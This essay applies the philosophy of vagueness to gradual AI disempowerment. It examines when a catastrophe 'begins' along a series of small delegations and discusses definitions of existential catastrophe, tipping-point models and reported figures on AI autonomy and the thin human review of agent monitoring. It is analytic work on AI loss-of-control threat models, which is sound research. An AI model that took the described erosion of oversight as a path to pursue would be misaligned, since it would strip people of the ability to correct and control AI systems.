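# Vagueness and the onset of gradual AI disempowerment

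## How handing decisions to AI step by step raises a paradox

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. Researchers who warn of it think it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning an event or process that destroys a large part of the value humanity's future could have had. Suppose it does. When did the catastrophe begin? Each transfer was small, so it is hard to believe that any one of them turned a good situation into a catastrophe, yet the whole series did. This is an instance of an old puzzle about vague words such as "heap", "bald" and "tall", which have no evident boundary. Philosophers have developed several rival answers to it.

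### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control to AI gradually, in contrast to the more familiar scenario in which a powerful AI system seizes control abruptly. On their account, large social systems serve people's interests partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers. People also have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. As AI takes over labour and judgement, states and firms need people less, which weakens one of the main things that kept them responsive to people. Votes and purchases also lose influence.

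In the economy, AI replaces workers and later the managers who allocate money and resources. In culture, a growing share of what people read and watch comes from AI systems. In politics, the end point is a techno-bureaucratic state that works effectively but gives citizens no part in governing, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the thesis. These losses reinforce each other. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend, so people who have lost influence in one domain have less with which to defend it in the others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues' description of the final stage, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

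People could surrender authority to AI without intending to or noticing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could cause this. Firms whose managers decline to use AI for decisions fall behind firms that use it, and replacing managers comes to seem inevitable, although no one set out to give up authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before the authority is gone. It also repeats a research priority from Kulveit and colleagues, to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people outsourcing more and more decisions "until such a point" where deciding for themselves makes no sense.

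These formulations assume that there is a point at which the catastrophe begins. That point, the onset, would be the first step at which "a catastrophe has happened" is true, if there is such a step.

### A delegation series

A delegation series is an ordered list of small steps that leads from a clearly safe state to a clearly catastrophic one. Each step hands slightly more decision-making to AI.

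Suppose a country has 200 important institutions, such as ministries, courts, banks, broadcasters, power companies and the army. At step 0, people do all the work. The institutions then hand over their decisions to AI in five rounds. They move one at a time within each round, so a round takes 200 steps and the whole series takes 1,000.

| Steps | The change each institution makes in turn | What it looks like in a benefits office |
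|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | AI drafts | AI writes a draft ruling on a claim; a clerk studies the claim and rewrites the draft |
| 201–400 | AI recommends | AI proposes to grant or refuse, with reasons; the clerk decides |
| 401–600 | AI decides, with review | AI issues the ruling; a clerk checks it and can overturn it |
| 601–800 | AI decides, without review | The ruling stands unless someone orders a special inquiry |
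| 801–1,000 | The institution removes the means of review | Nobody on the staff can read the records, redo the work or switch back |

Suppose the series ends as badly as the thesis allows, so that after step 1,000 the people of this country have no influence over any of the 200 institutions, no way of regaining it, and no secure access to food or shelter.

The early steps are ordinary practice. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives examples of limits on AI agents, such as allowing a system to draft but not send, or to recommend but not approve. Companies have begun to measure how many of these steps they have taken. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August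 2026, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, its system Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic made the measurement itself from internal records, and placed none of the measured work at AL5.

Each of the 1,000 steps can be divided into smaller ones. An office can give up review gradually. Its clerks can go from checking every ruling to checking nine in ten, cut the time they spend on each file from ten minutes to nine, or keep checking every file but stop thinking about what they read. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how overseers who receive too many requests for verification may start approving by rule of thumb, and how an organisation can end up keeping people in the chain merely to absorb liability for outcomes they do not control. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) adds that such reviewers may remain responsible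 on paper while it becomes hard to tell who is responsible in practice.

Anthropic's monitoring figures, which Mint also reports, show how fine the gradations are. An automatic monitor screens every action of the company's AI agents before it takes effect. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to a human. A reasonable person could say that this work is under human review, since those 50 cases most need human attention, or that it is not. Either way, it is hard to see how reviewing 49 cases instead of 50 could change the answer.

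Removing the means of review can be divided into small steps just as easily, although it looks more like a clean break. The staff who remember the manual procedure retire one by one. Going back to it would take a week at first, then a month, then a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares deeply embedded AI with power grids, which a society can shut off only with immense losses, and those losses also grow by small amounts.

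Handing over the army is a large step, but it can be divided into a thousand small ones, each covering one depot and one kind of order. The steps could also come in many other sequences because, as Chin and colleagues point out, control depends on who has it and at what level, so a group can lose it over minor matters and keep it over major ones. One route from step 0 to the end with steps this small is enough to raise the puzzle.

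### The sorites argument

The sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC, takes its name from *soros*, Greek for heap. The argument is that one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns what is not a heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such an argument: there must be a finite series of cases, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies; neighbouring cases must differ only slightly; and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The delegation series meets all three for the phrase "no catastrophe has happened".

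Write $S(n)$ for "after step $n$, no catastrophe has happened". The argument then runs:

1. $S(0)$. Before any institution has handed anything over, no AI catastrophe has happened.
2. For every $n$ from 0 to 999, if $S(n)$ then $S(n+1)$.
3. Therefore $S(1000)$.

The general claim in line 2, the tolerance premise, is that if no catastrophe has happened after one step, none has happened after the next. Line 3 follows from applying this premise repeatedly. $S(0)$ and the first instance of the premise give $S(1)$, and $S(1)$ and the second instance give $S(2)$. A thousand inferences lead to $S(1000)$, the conclusion that no catastrophe has happened in a country whose people have lost all influence and cannot count on eating. The reasoning also works in reverse. If a catastrophe has happened after step 1,000, and undoing a single step never makes the difference, then a catastrophe had already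 happened at step 0, when people still did everything.

The tolerance premise is intuitively compelling. Suppose that at step 737 a port authority stops checking its AI's rulings, while the other 199 institutions stay exactly as they were. If the country was not in a catastrophe before that step, few people would say that the port authority's change put it in one. People reason the same way in private life. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the "mañana paradox", in which it never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow, and on the dieter for whom one more chocolate makes no significant difference. A minister who considers only the next transfer of decisions to AI is in a similar position, because no single transfer seems to matter much.

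We have to reject some part of the argument or accept its conclusion, and most of the options are unattractive. Rejecting $S(0)$ means saying that the AI catastrophe had already happened before there was any AI. Accepting $S(1000)$ means that no stage in the series could count as a catastrophe. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that logic does not apply to vague words, but nearly everything people say about society is vague, so logic would not apply to the arguments for the disempowerment thesis either. Some logicians instead change the definition of a valid argument, but most philosophers reject the tolerance premise.

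Graff (1997) insists in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* that rejecting the principle that one small step makes no difference does not yet solve the paradox. In her example, a man who weighs 100 pounds is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce is still thin, so the man would still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. Nearly everyone agrees that the principle about the ounce must be wrong, but denying it commits us to other claims that are hard to accept.

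In classical logic, the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false, a general claim is false only if it has a counterexample. A counterexample to "if $S(n)$ then $S(n+1)$" is a number for which the first part is true and the second false. So

$$\neg\forall n\,\bigl(S(n)\rightarrow S(n+1)\bigr)\quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad\exists n\,\bigl(S(n)\wedge\neg S(n+1)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side means that the series has a last safe step, a state in which no catastrophe has happened, followed immediately by one in which it has.

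The same result follows without mentioning tolerance, from just the assumptions that $S(0)$ is true and $S(1000)$ is false. Some steps in the series are then catastrophic, and since any non-empty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, there is a first catastrophic step, $k$. It cannot be 0, so step $k-1$ exists and is safe, and $k$ is the onset. There is only one such $k$, because once a catastrophe has happened it remains true that it has happened. Two harmless-looking assumptions and ordinary logic thus imply that a single step is fatal. If $k$ is 737, the country loses its future when it hands the port authority's decisions to AI.

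The derivation appears to show that "catastrophe" has a cutoff, an exact boundary between two neighbouring steps, with the word true on one side and false on the other. This is odd because people who understand the word perfectly well see a penumbra instead. A penumbra is the whole range of borderline cases between the clear ones, where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Step 150 is clearly safe, since AI only drafts at that point, and step 1,000 is clearly catastrophic. Step 737 is plausibly borderline, and more information about the country would not change that. Someone who knew every ruling, budget and line of code in all 200 institutions could still be unsure whether the word applies.

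### Three replies, and a separate question

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts three theories among the most popular responses to the paradox, and each can be read as a reply to the commitment to a last safe step. Epistemicism accepts that there is an exact last safe step but holds that nobody can know which one it is. Supervaluationism also accepts that there is a last safe step, but denies that any particular borderline step is determinately the last safe one. On this view, as List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) explain in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, a sentence is determinately true only if it is true according to all specifications of its words. Degree theories replace the cutoff with a gradual change, so that "a catastrophe has happened" has a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true) that rises gradually over the steps.

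None of the three bears on whether any country will go through the series of steps, which is a disputed question about causes. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as their proponents describe, because they leave out the resistance and conflict that would counter the process. If he is right, delegation might stop at step 300 or reverse, but that wouldn't settle whether step 737 would have been a catastrophe had anyone reached it. A reader convinced that disempowerment is coming is no better able than he is to say where it would begin. The two questions do overlap in forecasting. A forecaster who gives a probability that "a catastrophe will have happened by 2100" has to decide which possible histories count, and a history that ends among the borderline cases is hard to classify however well one knows it.

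Little work connects vagueness with AI disempowerment, and no publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply these three theories to it. Each theory's implications for AI are therefore inferred from the philosophical texts, except where a named source draws the connection. Chin and colleagues come closest when they remark that control "is not a binary state", but that is a claim about degrees, and degrees alone do not produce vagueness. Temperature comes in degrees, for example, yet "above 30 degrees Celsius" has an exact boundary. Graded control makes it possible to build a delegation series, but the paradox also requires a word with no evident boundary along that series, in this case "catastrophe".

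## Why "catastrophe" has no exact boundary in its definitions

A definition can give a vague word an exact boundary, as "above 30 degrees Celsius" would do for "hot". A definition like that for "existential catastrophe" would identify one step of the delegation series as the onset. The definition that comes closest to this doesn't cover disempowerment, and the definitions that cover it use words such as "drastic" and "large" without giving numbers.

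Extinction comes closest to giving "catastrophe" an exact boundary. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) call it a "fairly crisp" approach to count only events that end the existence of our descendants. They reject it because of cases such as a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth, with no chance of escape for anyone, thousands of years before a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the worst of the damage happened when the regime took over. Gradual disempowerment raises the same problem, since it could leave billions of people alive.

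### Destroying humanity's potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known broader definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). He defines an existential risk as one that could either prematurely wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe.

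Disempowerment by advanced AI would probably be what Bostrom calls a flawed realization, in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it could but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He counts a flaw as irremediable if nobody can feasibly fix it later, and as dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. These definitions help with clear cases, such as his example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem with great technology lying unused, but they don't help much with borderline cases because "feasibly" and "a small part" are vague too.

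Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He describes this as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which can include a world where civilization survives in a terrible form. He doesn't specify exactly how much potential must be lost, writing "I leave the thresholds vague" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*), but he adds that the greater part must be gone and very little remain. A future that keeps 40% of humanity's potential meets the first condition but not the second. Convergence Analysis would prefer to say "the vast majority" of potential, which excludes the 40% case but leaves it unclear whether a loss of 80% is enough.

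It is also unclear what potential is. Ord considers the suggestion that it is the value of the best future that remains possible. This would give an exact boundary, because a future is either possible or it isn't. But Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, objects that the boundary would be in the wrong place. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so humanity's potential in this sense has hardly changed, yet the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe. She adds that, strictly speaking, even extinction might leave potential intact, because a quantum fluctuation could conceivably bring everyone back.

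Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a similar case against Bostrom's definition. If a regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, it seems odd not to call its arrival an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to avoid it as a regime with no escape. But it is also odd to call it one, because humanity might escape, and then the loss would not have been permanent. They conclude that potential "isn't binary". If potential can be partly lost, a definition has to specify how much loss counts as a catastrophe.

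### A large fraction of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore replace potential with expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves works out several versions of this idea. The version that best suits a series of steps compares two times, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if and only if

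$$E[V,p_{t_1}]-E[V,p_{t_2}]\;>\;\alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p_{t_1}]-E[V,p^{X}_{t_1}]\bigr).$$

Here $V$ is the value of the future, and $p_t$ gives the objective chances of the possible futures at time $t$. $X$ is the proposition that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly, and $p^{X}_{t_1}$ gives the chances at $t_1$ if $X$ were true. (The working paper prints $t_2$ in the last term, but the explanation below the formula uses $t_1$.) The left side is the expected value lost between the two times. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction at $t_1$ would have destroyed, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that value whose loss counts as catastrophic. Suppose the future is worth 100 units at $t_1$ and extinction is worth 0. With $\alpha$ at 50%, a catastrophe occurs if the expected value falls below 50.

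Greaves slightly prefers a version based on the probabilities that the available evidence supports, and she would add that the loss must be permanent. But all her expected-value formulas contain $\alpha$, and she does not fix its value. She calls the value "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and thinks this is desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way. She says $\alpha$ might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable. The research organisation Forethought is stricter, using "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value.

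The choice of $\alpha$ would matter less if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, because any fraction from about 10% to 90% would then sort completed histories in the same way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom's view that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. The essay argues that they probably vary continuously. A permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society, from the worst to the best, and groups with different aims might divide the universe's resources among themselves. The essay also describes a world government that would make the future permanently 5% worse, a serious loss that nobody would call an existential catastrophe.

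Even if Bostrom is right about the futures, the onset would still not be sharp, because expected value depends on probabilities, and a series of small steps can gradually move probability from the good futures to the bad ones.

### An example with steps of 1%

Suppose the future is worth 100 units if people keep their influence over it and 0 if they lose it, and that immediate extinction is also worth 0. At step 0 people are certain to keep their influence. Each step then removes 1% of whatever chance remains, and so 1% of the remaining expected value. The expected value falls from 100 to 99, then to 98.01, and so on. After $n$ steps the fraction lost is

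$$L(n)=1-0.99^{n}.$$

This simplified series uses equal steps to make the arithmetic easy. Its step numbers do not match those of the country with 200 institutions, where the early steps cause almost no loss. The table shows the step at which the loss first exceeds various values of $\alpha$.

| Fraction $\alpha$ that counts as catastrophic | First step at which the loss exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69 |
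| 60% | 92 |
| 75% | 138 |
| 90% | 230 |
| 99% | 459 |

Step 69 takes the total loss from 49.5% to 50.02%, and step 230 takes it from 89.99% to 90.09%. Apart from crossing the 50% and 90% lines, neither step differs much from its neighbours. No single step causes a loss close to either figure. The first step causes the largest loss, one unit out of 100, and by step 230 the loss per step is only a tenth of a unit.

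Setting $\alpha$ at exactly 50% gives an exact onset, step 69. But 51% moves the onset to step 71, and it is hard to see why 50% would be right and 51% wrong. Each of the 162 steps from 69 to 230 is the onset for some value of $\alpha$ between the two that Greaves finds reasonable.

Even with $\alpha$ fixed, the inequality also allows a catastrophe to occur over a long stretch of steps when none occurs between any two neighbouring steps in it. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are neighbouring steps, the loss between them is always 1%, which is too small to be a catastrophe. If $t_1$ is step 0 and $t_2$ is step 69, the loss is large enough. Definitions that refer to "an event" have the same difficulty, since whether a catastrophe has occurred depends on whether we treat the 69 steps as one event or as 69.

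### Where to start counting

The result also depends on the baseline, the time $t_1$ from which we measure the loss. Imagine that society takes ten of these steps a year and that a government office reviews the situation annually by comparing it with five years earlier. Once the office has five years to look back on, every review covers 50 steps and finds a loss of

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39.5\%.$$

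This is bad, but it is below 50%, so the office does not report a catastrophe. It finds the same figure each following year. After a century, or 1,000 steps, the expected value has fallen from 100 units to about 0.004, and the office has never reported a catastrophe, even though its arithmetic is correct. As long as each step removes 1% of the remaining expected value, the office can never find a loss above 50% by reviewing fewer than 69 steps, or a loss above 90% by reviewing fewer than 230.

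This happens because the inequality compares the loss with the expected value at $t_1$. When the baseline moves forward, the office compares each loss with a future that is already much worse.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have a reason for letting the baseline move, although keeping it at step 0 would be the obvious remedy. In their example, humanity enters a totalitarian regime with a slight hope of escape and later loses that hope too. They count this as two existential catastrophes because each event destroys most of the expected value that was left. If we apply the same idea to the 1% series and set a new baseline after each catastrophe, the 1,000 steps contain 14 catastrophes with $\alpha$ at 50% and four with $\alpha$ at 90%.

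Real history doesn't have a step 0 either, so the baseline is another source of vagueness, separate from the size of $\alpha$. One person might measure the loss of human influence from the first computers and another from the first chatbots, and neither is obviously mistaken. In the 1% series, starting the count at step 20 instead of step 0 moves the 50% onset from step 69 to step 89.

Greaves discusses a related problem about catastrophes that are already known. Suppose a dictatorship locked itself in permanently in 2010 and everyone has known this ever since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the lock-in, so relative to that evidence it causes no further loss and does not seem to be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that one answer is to evaluate the lock-in relative to the evidence people had before it happened. This works for an event with a date but helps less with a gradual process,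 because we would first need to know when the process began to say what evidence people had before it.

### What counts as disempowerment

Perhaps we could avoid fractions of value by describing the outcome directly. Greaves notes that picking out the cases that matter most in practice can make a definition more descriptive, but usually also makes it narrower. For gradual disempowerment, the natural description is a permanent loss of human influence.

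*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory, together with the loss of realistic mechanisms for restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may hand over many decisions and still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. Several parts of this definition are vague.

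One source of vagueness is how much influence people must lose before the loss counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a number from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong influence. They say the scale is not calibrated and has no universal threshold. In their view, meaningful agency requires a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but it does not require people to supervise every action. The public would have some of this ability whether it won one challenge in three or one in thirty.

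It is also unclear which domains matter and whose influence counts. Suppose people in the country with 200 institutions still run the schools and the broadcasters, while AI runs the banks, the power companies and the army. To measure people's overall influence, we would need to decide how much a school counts compared with an army. Or suppose that only a committee of twelve people can overrule the AI systems. Humans still have influence in that country, but almost all of its people have lost theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale leaves open how influence is distributed and which decisions people can still contest.

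Permanence raises similar questions. Sienicki and Sienicki exclude temporary delegation and any finite interruption of control. Taken literally, this excludes even a ten-thousand-year loss of influence if people eventually recovered. Few people would want to be that strict, but if a loss of ten thousand years counts as permanent, then one of 9,999 years surely does too.

The idea of a realistic means of restoration is also vague. Parliament might keep the legal right to switch off the system that runs the power grid even though no engineer can run the grid without it. People would have a realistic way back if training new engineers took a month, but probably not if it took sixty years and caused blackouts throughout. In Greaves's example of a dictatorship, the way out is a rebellion with a 1% chance of success, which most people would not call realistic. If the chance were 20%, they might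 disagree about whether it was.

These questions are partly independent. One person can be strict about how much influence people must lose and relaxed about how long the loss must last, while another is the reverse, so they will disagree about different steps. Describing the outcome doesn't fully avoid the question of value either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people might be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and prosperous, and that the loss is existential only if it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential. This again raises Bostrom's question of how much curtailment is drastic.

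### Catastrophes that nobody has noticed

A catastrophe can also happen before anyone affected has evidence of it. In a case Greaves calls Secret lock-in, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this, so everyone else might go on hoping for as long as humanity lasts.

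Suppose people eventually discover the truth. Their expectations for the future collapse that day, but intuitively the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictatorship took over. Greaves shows that some definitions get this wrong. If we measure the loss by how much people's expectations fall when they learn of an event, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. She prefers to ask what the event would cause. Discovering a lock-in does not cause one, so the discovery does not make the future worse. The version with objective chances gives the same result, because the chance of recovery had already disappeared at the takeover.

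Convergence Analysis quotes passages in which Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before most of the harm. It adds that humanity could lose its potential slowly or without noticing, and cites a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong.

Gradual disempowerment could be hidden in this way. If nobody can measure the losses in the 1% series, people at step 300 may reasonably believe that their future is still worth nearly 100 units when it is worth about 5. Better evidence would correct that belief, just as a defector from the inner core could end the secrecy in Greaves's case. But that evidence would not settle where the catastrophe began. Someone with perfect measurements would know that the future was worth 50.5 units after step 68 and 49.98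 after step 69, and would still have to decide whether losing half of it was enough to count as a catastrophe.

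## Tipping points in society are not the same as blurred boundaries in a word

Someone who asks when the catastrophe began may lack facts about society, such as how fast clerks forget their work, whether a government could still retrain them, or whether an army could operate without its AI systems. Research can reduce this ignorance, but in the 1% series, even perfect measurements would leave open whether "catastrophe" was the right word.

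The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes borderline cases as "inquiry resistant", because neither measurement nor analysis of the word can settle them. In one of its examples, someone cuts off one of a two-headed man's heads, and we can't say whether he has been decapitated even though we know exactly what happened. We could stipulate that "decapitate" means removing a head, but according to the encyclopedia, this would only replace the question with a different one that sounds the same.

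Gradual disempowerment could involve both a tipping point and a blurred boundary. A country may pass a point after which it cannot regain control, and people who study the country could locate that point without settling whether the catastrophe began there.

### Feedback and hysteresis in one office

A tipping point is a level of some quantity in the world beyond which a system changes fast or cannot easily return to its earlier state. An example with invented numbers, based on the benefits office from the delegation series, can show how one arises.

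Suppose a ruling by a well-practised clerk costs an office 100 pounds. Clerks who decide fewer cases become slower and make more mistakes, so for every tenth of its rulings that the office gives to AI, a clerk's ruling costs 10 pounds more. Each year the office moves a tenth of its rulings to whichever is cheaper, the clerks or the AI.

At first a ruling costs 100 pounds from a clerk and 120 pounds from an AI, so the clerks keep all the work. Then the price of an AI ruling falls to 99 pounds, and the office hands over a tenth of its rulings that year to save one pound on each. The clerks get out of practice, their cost rises to 110 pounds a ruling, and AI now saves 11 pounds. The office hands over another tenth the next year, and the saving rises to 21 pounds. After ten years the clerks decide nothing. This is reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. The tipping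 point is 100 pounds, because the office would have handed over nothing if the AI price had stopped at 101 pounds.

If the AI price then goes back up to 120 pounds, the clerks do not get their work back, because a ruling by an unpractised clerk costs 200 pounds. The office returns to its clerks only if the AI price rises above 200 pounds. The glossary of Global Tipping Points (2023) calls this hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on its history, and reversing a change requires going back further than the point where the system tipped.

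At prices between 100 and 200 pounds, the outcome depends on the share of rulings the office has already handed over to AI. With AI at 120 pounds, the dividing line is 20%. An office that has handed over 10% of its rulings has clerks who cost 110 pounds, so it takes the work back. An office that has handed over 30% has clerks who cost 130 pounds, so it hands over the rest.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar structure in a model of people who use AI while learning a skill. If the share of work they delegate is fixed, their skill settles at one level wherever it starts. If they adjust that share as they go, there can be two stable outcomes, one with continued learning and one with persistent delegation and skill loss. More capable AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to skill loss, even though its help seems beneficial for longer. The model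 is deliberately simplified and does not estimate where the tipping point would be for real people.

The tipping point in the office is not vague, because someone could calculate it from the costs or, without knowing them, find it by studying the clerks.

### The enrichment paradox

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) applies this kind of feedback to whole populations. The title refers to a result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations. In the paper's model, better AI can destabilise human skill.

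The model has two variables that range from 0 to 1. $H$ is human capability, and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. They change over time according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD,$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\gamma(K-H)(1-D)D+\delta D(1-D)\bar{D}.$$

The first equation assumes that people need some existing skill to learn more, learn only by practising, and forget what they don't use. They learn at rate $\alpha$ on the tasks they still do and forget at rate $\beta$ on the tasks they delegate. The small number $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn slowly from nothing. In the second equation, $K$ is the capability of AI and $\bar{D}$ is the average delegation around a person. People delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of these two effects.

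If $K$ is below 1, two states are stable. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing; in the other, they have no capability and delegate everything. When $K$ reaches 1, the state of full capability stops being stable.

Park and colleagues then simulate 100 people with some random variation, for 200 time steps. They do 50 runs for each of 50 values of $K$ from 0.50 to 0.99. Average capability at the end stays above 0.80 when $K$ is below 0.80, but is 0.594 when $K$ is 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They locate a critical threshold at about 0.85 and say that capability "drops discontinuously" there.

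But they define the threshold as the value of $K$ at which the curve is steepest. Any smooth curve that falls faster in some places than in others has a steepest part, so finding one does not show that the curve jumps. Similarly, the month in which a child grows fastest is not the month in which the child becomes tall. The steepest slope in the simulations is 12, so capability falls by about 0.12 when $K$ rises by 0.01, which is one step on the grid. Repeating the simulations with smaller steps could test for a jump. The measured slope would double each time the step halved if there were a jump, but would stay near 12 if the curve were smooth.

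The average could still hide sudden changes in individuals. Park and colleagues explain that random variation pushes people across the boundary into dependence before $K$ reaches 1, and if they cross at different times, many small collapses could produce a smooth average. The threshold also moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers vary the model's constants, and it may depend on the starting point as well. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so AI with a $K$ of 0.85 is better than most of them from the start.

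The evidence from real populations does not test the threshold. Park and colleagues fit their first equation to mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of delegation, and the fit is close ($R^2=0.946$). But the threshold depends on the second equation, in which people delegate more as AI outperforms them. When delegation comes from outside data, the first equation has only one stable level of skill for each level of delegation. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, and say that current evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not the threshold.

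If the threshold were real, AI might have crossed it already. Park and colleagues estimate $K$ by dividing AI scores on four professional benchmarks by human scores. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86, or 0.83 using a lower estimate of its bar exam result. Later AI models are well above 0.85. Nobody would date an existential catastrophe to March 2023 on this basis, because even in Park and colleagues' model, people lose their skills over many time steps after AI becomes capable enough.

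### How irreversible is the loss?

Park and colleagues describe dependence as irreversible and write that even removing AI completely cannot restore capability. But their equation allows recovery because $\varepsilon$ is greater than zero. They acknowledge this elsewhere, but say recovery would be too slow to matter. In their supplement, they estimate that with no AI, people would need about 2,000 time units to get from zero to half capability. In the main text, they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same $\varepsilon$.

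Solving the first equation with $D=0$ and their baseline learning rate of 0.05 gives

$$t=\frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon}=\frac{\ln 102}{0.0505}\approx 92.$$

The figure of 2,000 comes from assuming that people regain full capability at the initial, slowest rate. In the equation, recovery speeds up as skill returns, and at a capability of 0.1 it is about ten times as fast as at zero. People who start with full capability and delegate everything lose half of it in about 23 units of time. Recovery takes four times as long as that loss, but the equation does not support the paper's claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

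The figure of 92 units also applies only if people stop using AI. In the model they have no reason to stop, since AI outperforms them and they delegate whatever it does better. Dependence is stable mainly because of this choice, and a society might choose differently. Park and colleagues simulate one alternative, in which rules require people to do some tasks without AI. With $K$ at 0.90, capability ends at 0.159 with no rule, 0.305 if people must do a fifth of tasks themselves, and 0.528 if they must do two fifths.

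Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutional processes cannot rebuild human capacity. Until they cross it, institutions can still find the money and people to restore lost expertise. After that, restoring it would require such large and sustained investment, in competition with highly capable AI, that no institution would have good reason to pay for it. Sahoo says the threshold varies with how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated, and how the loss of capacity is distributed among their levels.

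In his model human capacity $C$ changes from year to year according to

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha\,u_t),$$

where $D_t$ is again the share of decisions delegated and $u_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. He estimates that institutions would reach the threshold in about 18 years, or about 25 if people had formal ways to contest AI decisions. This equation does not produce a threshold by itself. It has no term that would let capacity rise, so every loss is permanent, including the first. The threshold comes from Sahoo's argument about what institutions would be willing to pay for. Its position affects the date: if institutions delegate everything and let their skills go unused, capacity falls below 10% in year 13 and below 5% in year 17.

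Kulveit and colleagues call for research to find such thresholds and suggest measurements that might help, such as the complexity of legislation and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. These measurements could reveal where a system starts to change quickly, but researchers would also have to decide when human influence is "critically compromised", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for both kinds of work: a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and methods like time-series forecasting to detect it.

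### If people resist

In Jedlička's view, gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk. They leave out resistance, a form of negative feedback in which a change provokes a response that hinders it. He expects people who lose work or autonomy to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811–1812. Such revolts often had only brief effects, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. The path to disempowerment could then branch or reverse.

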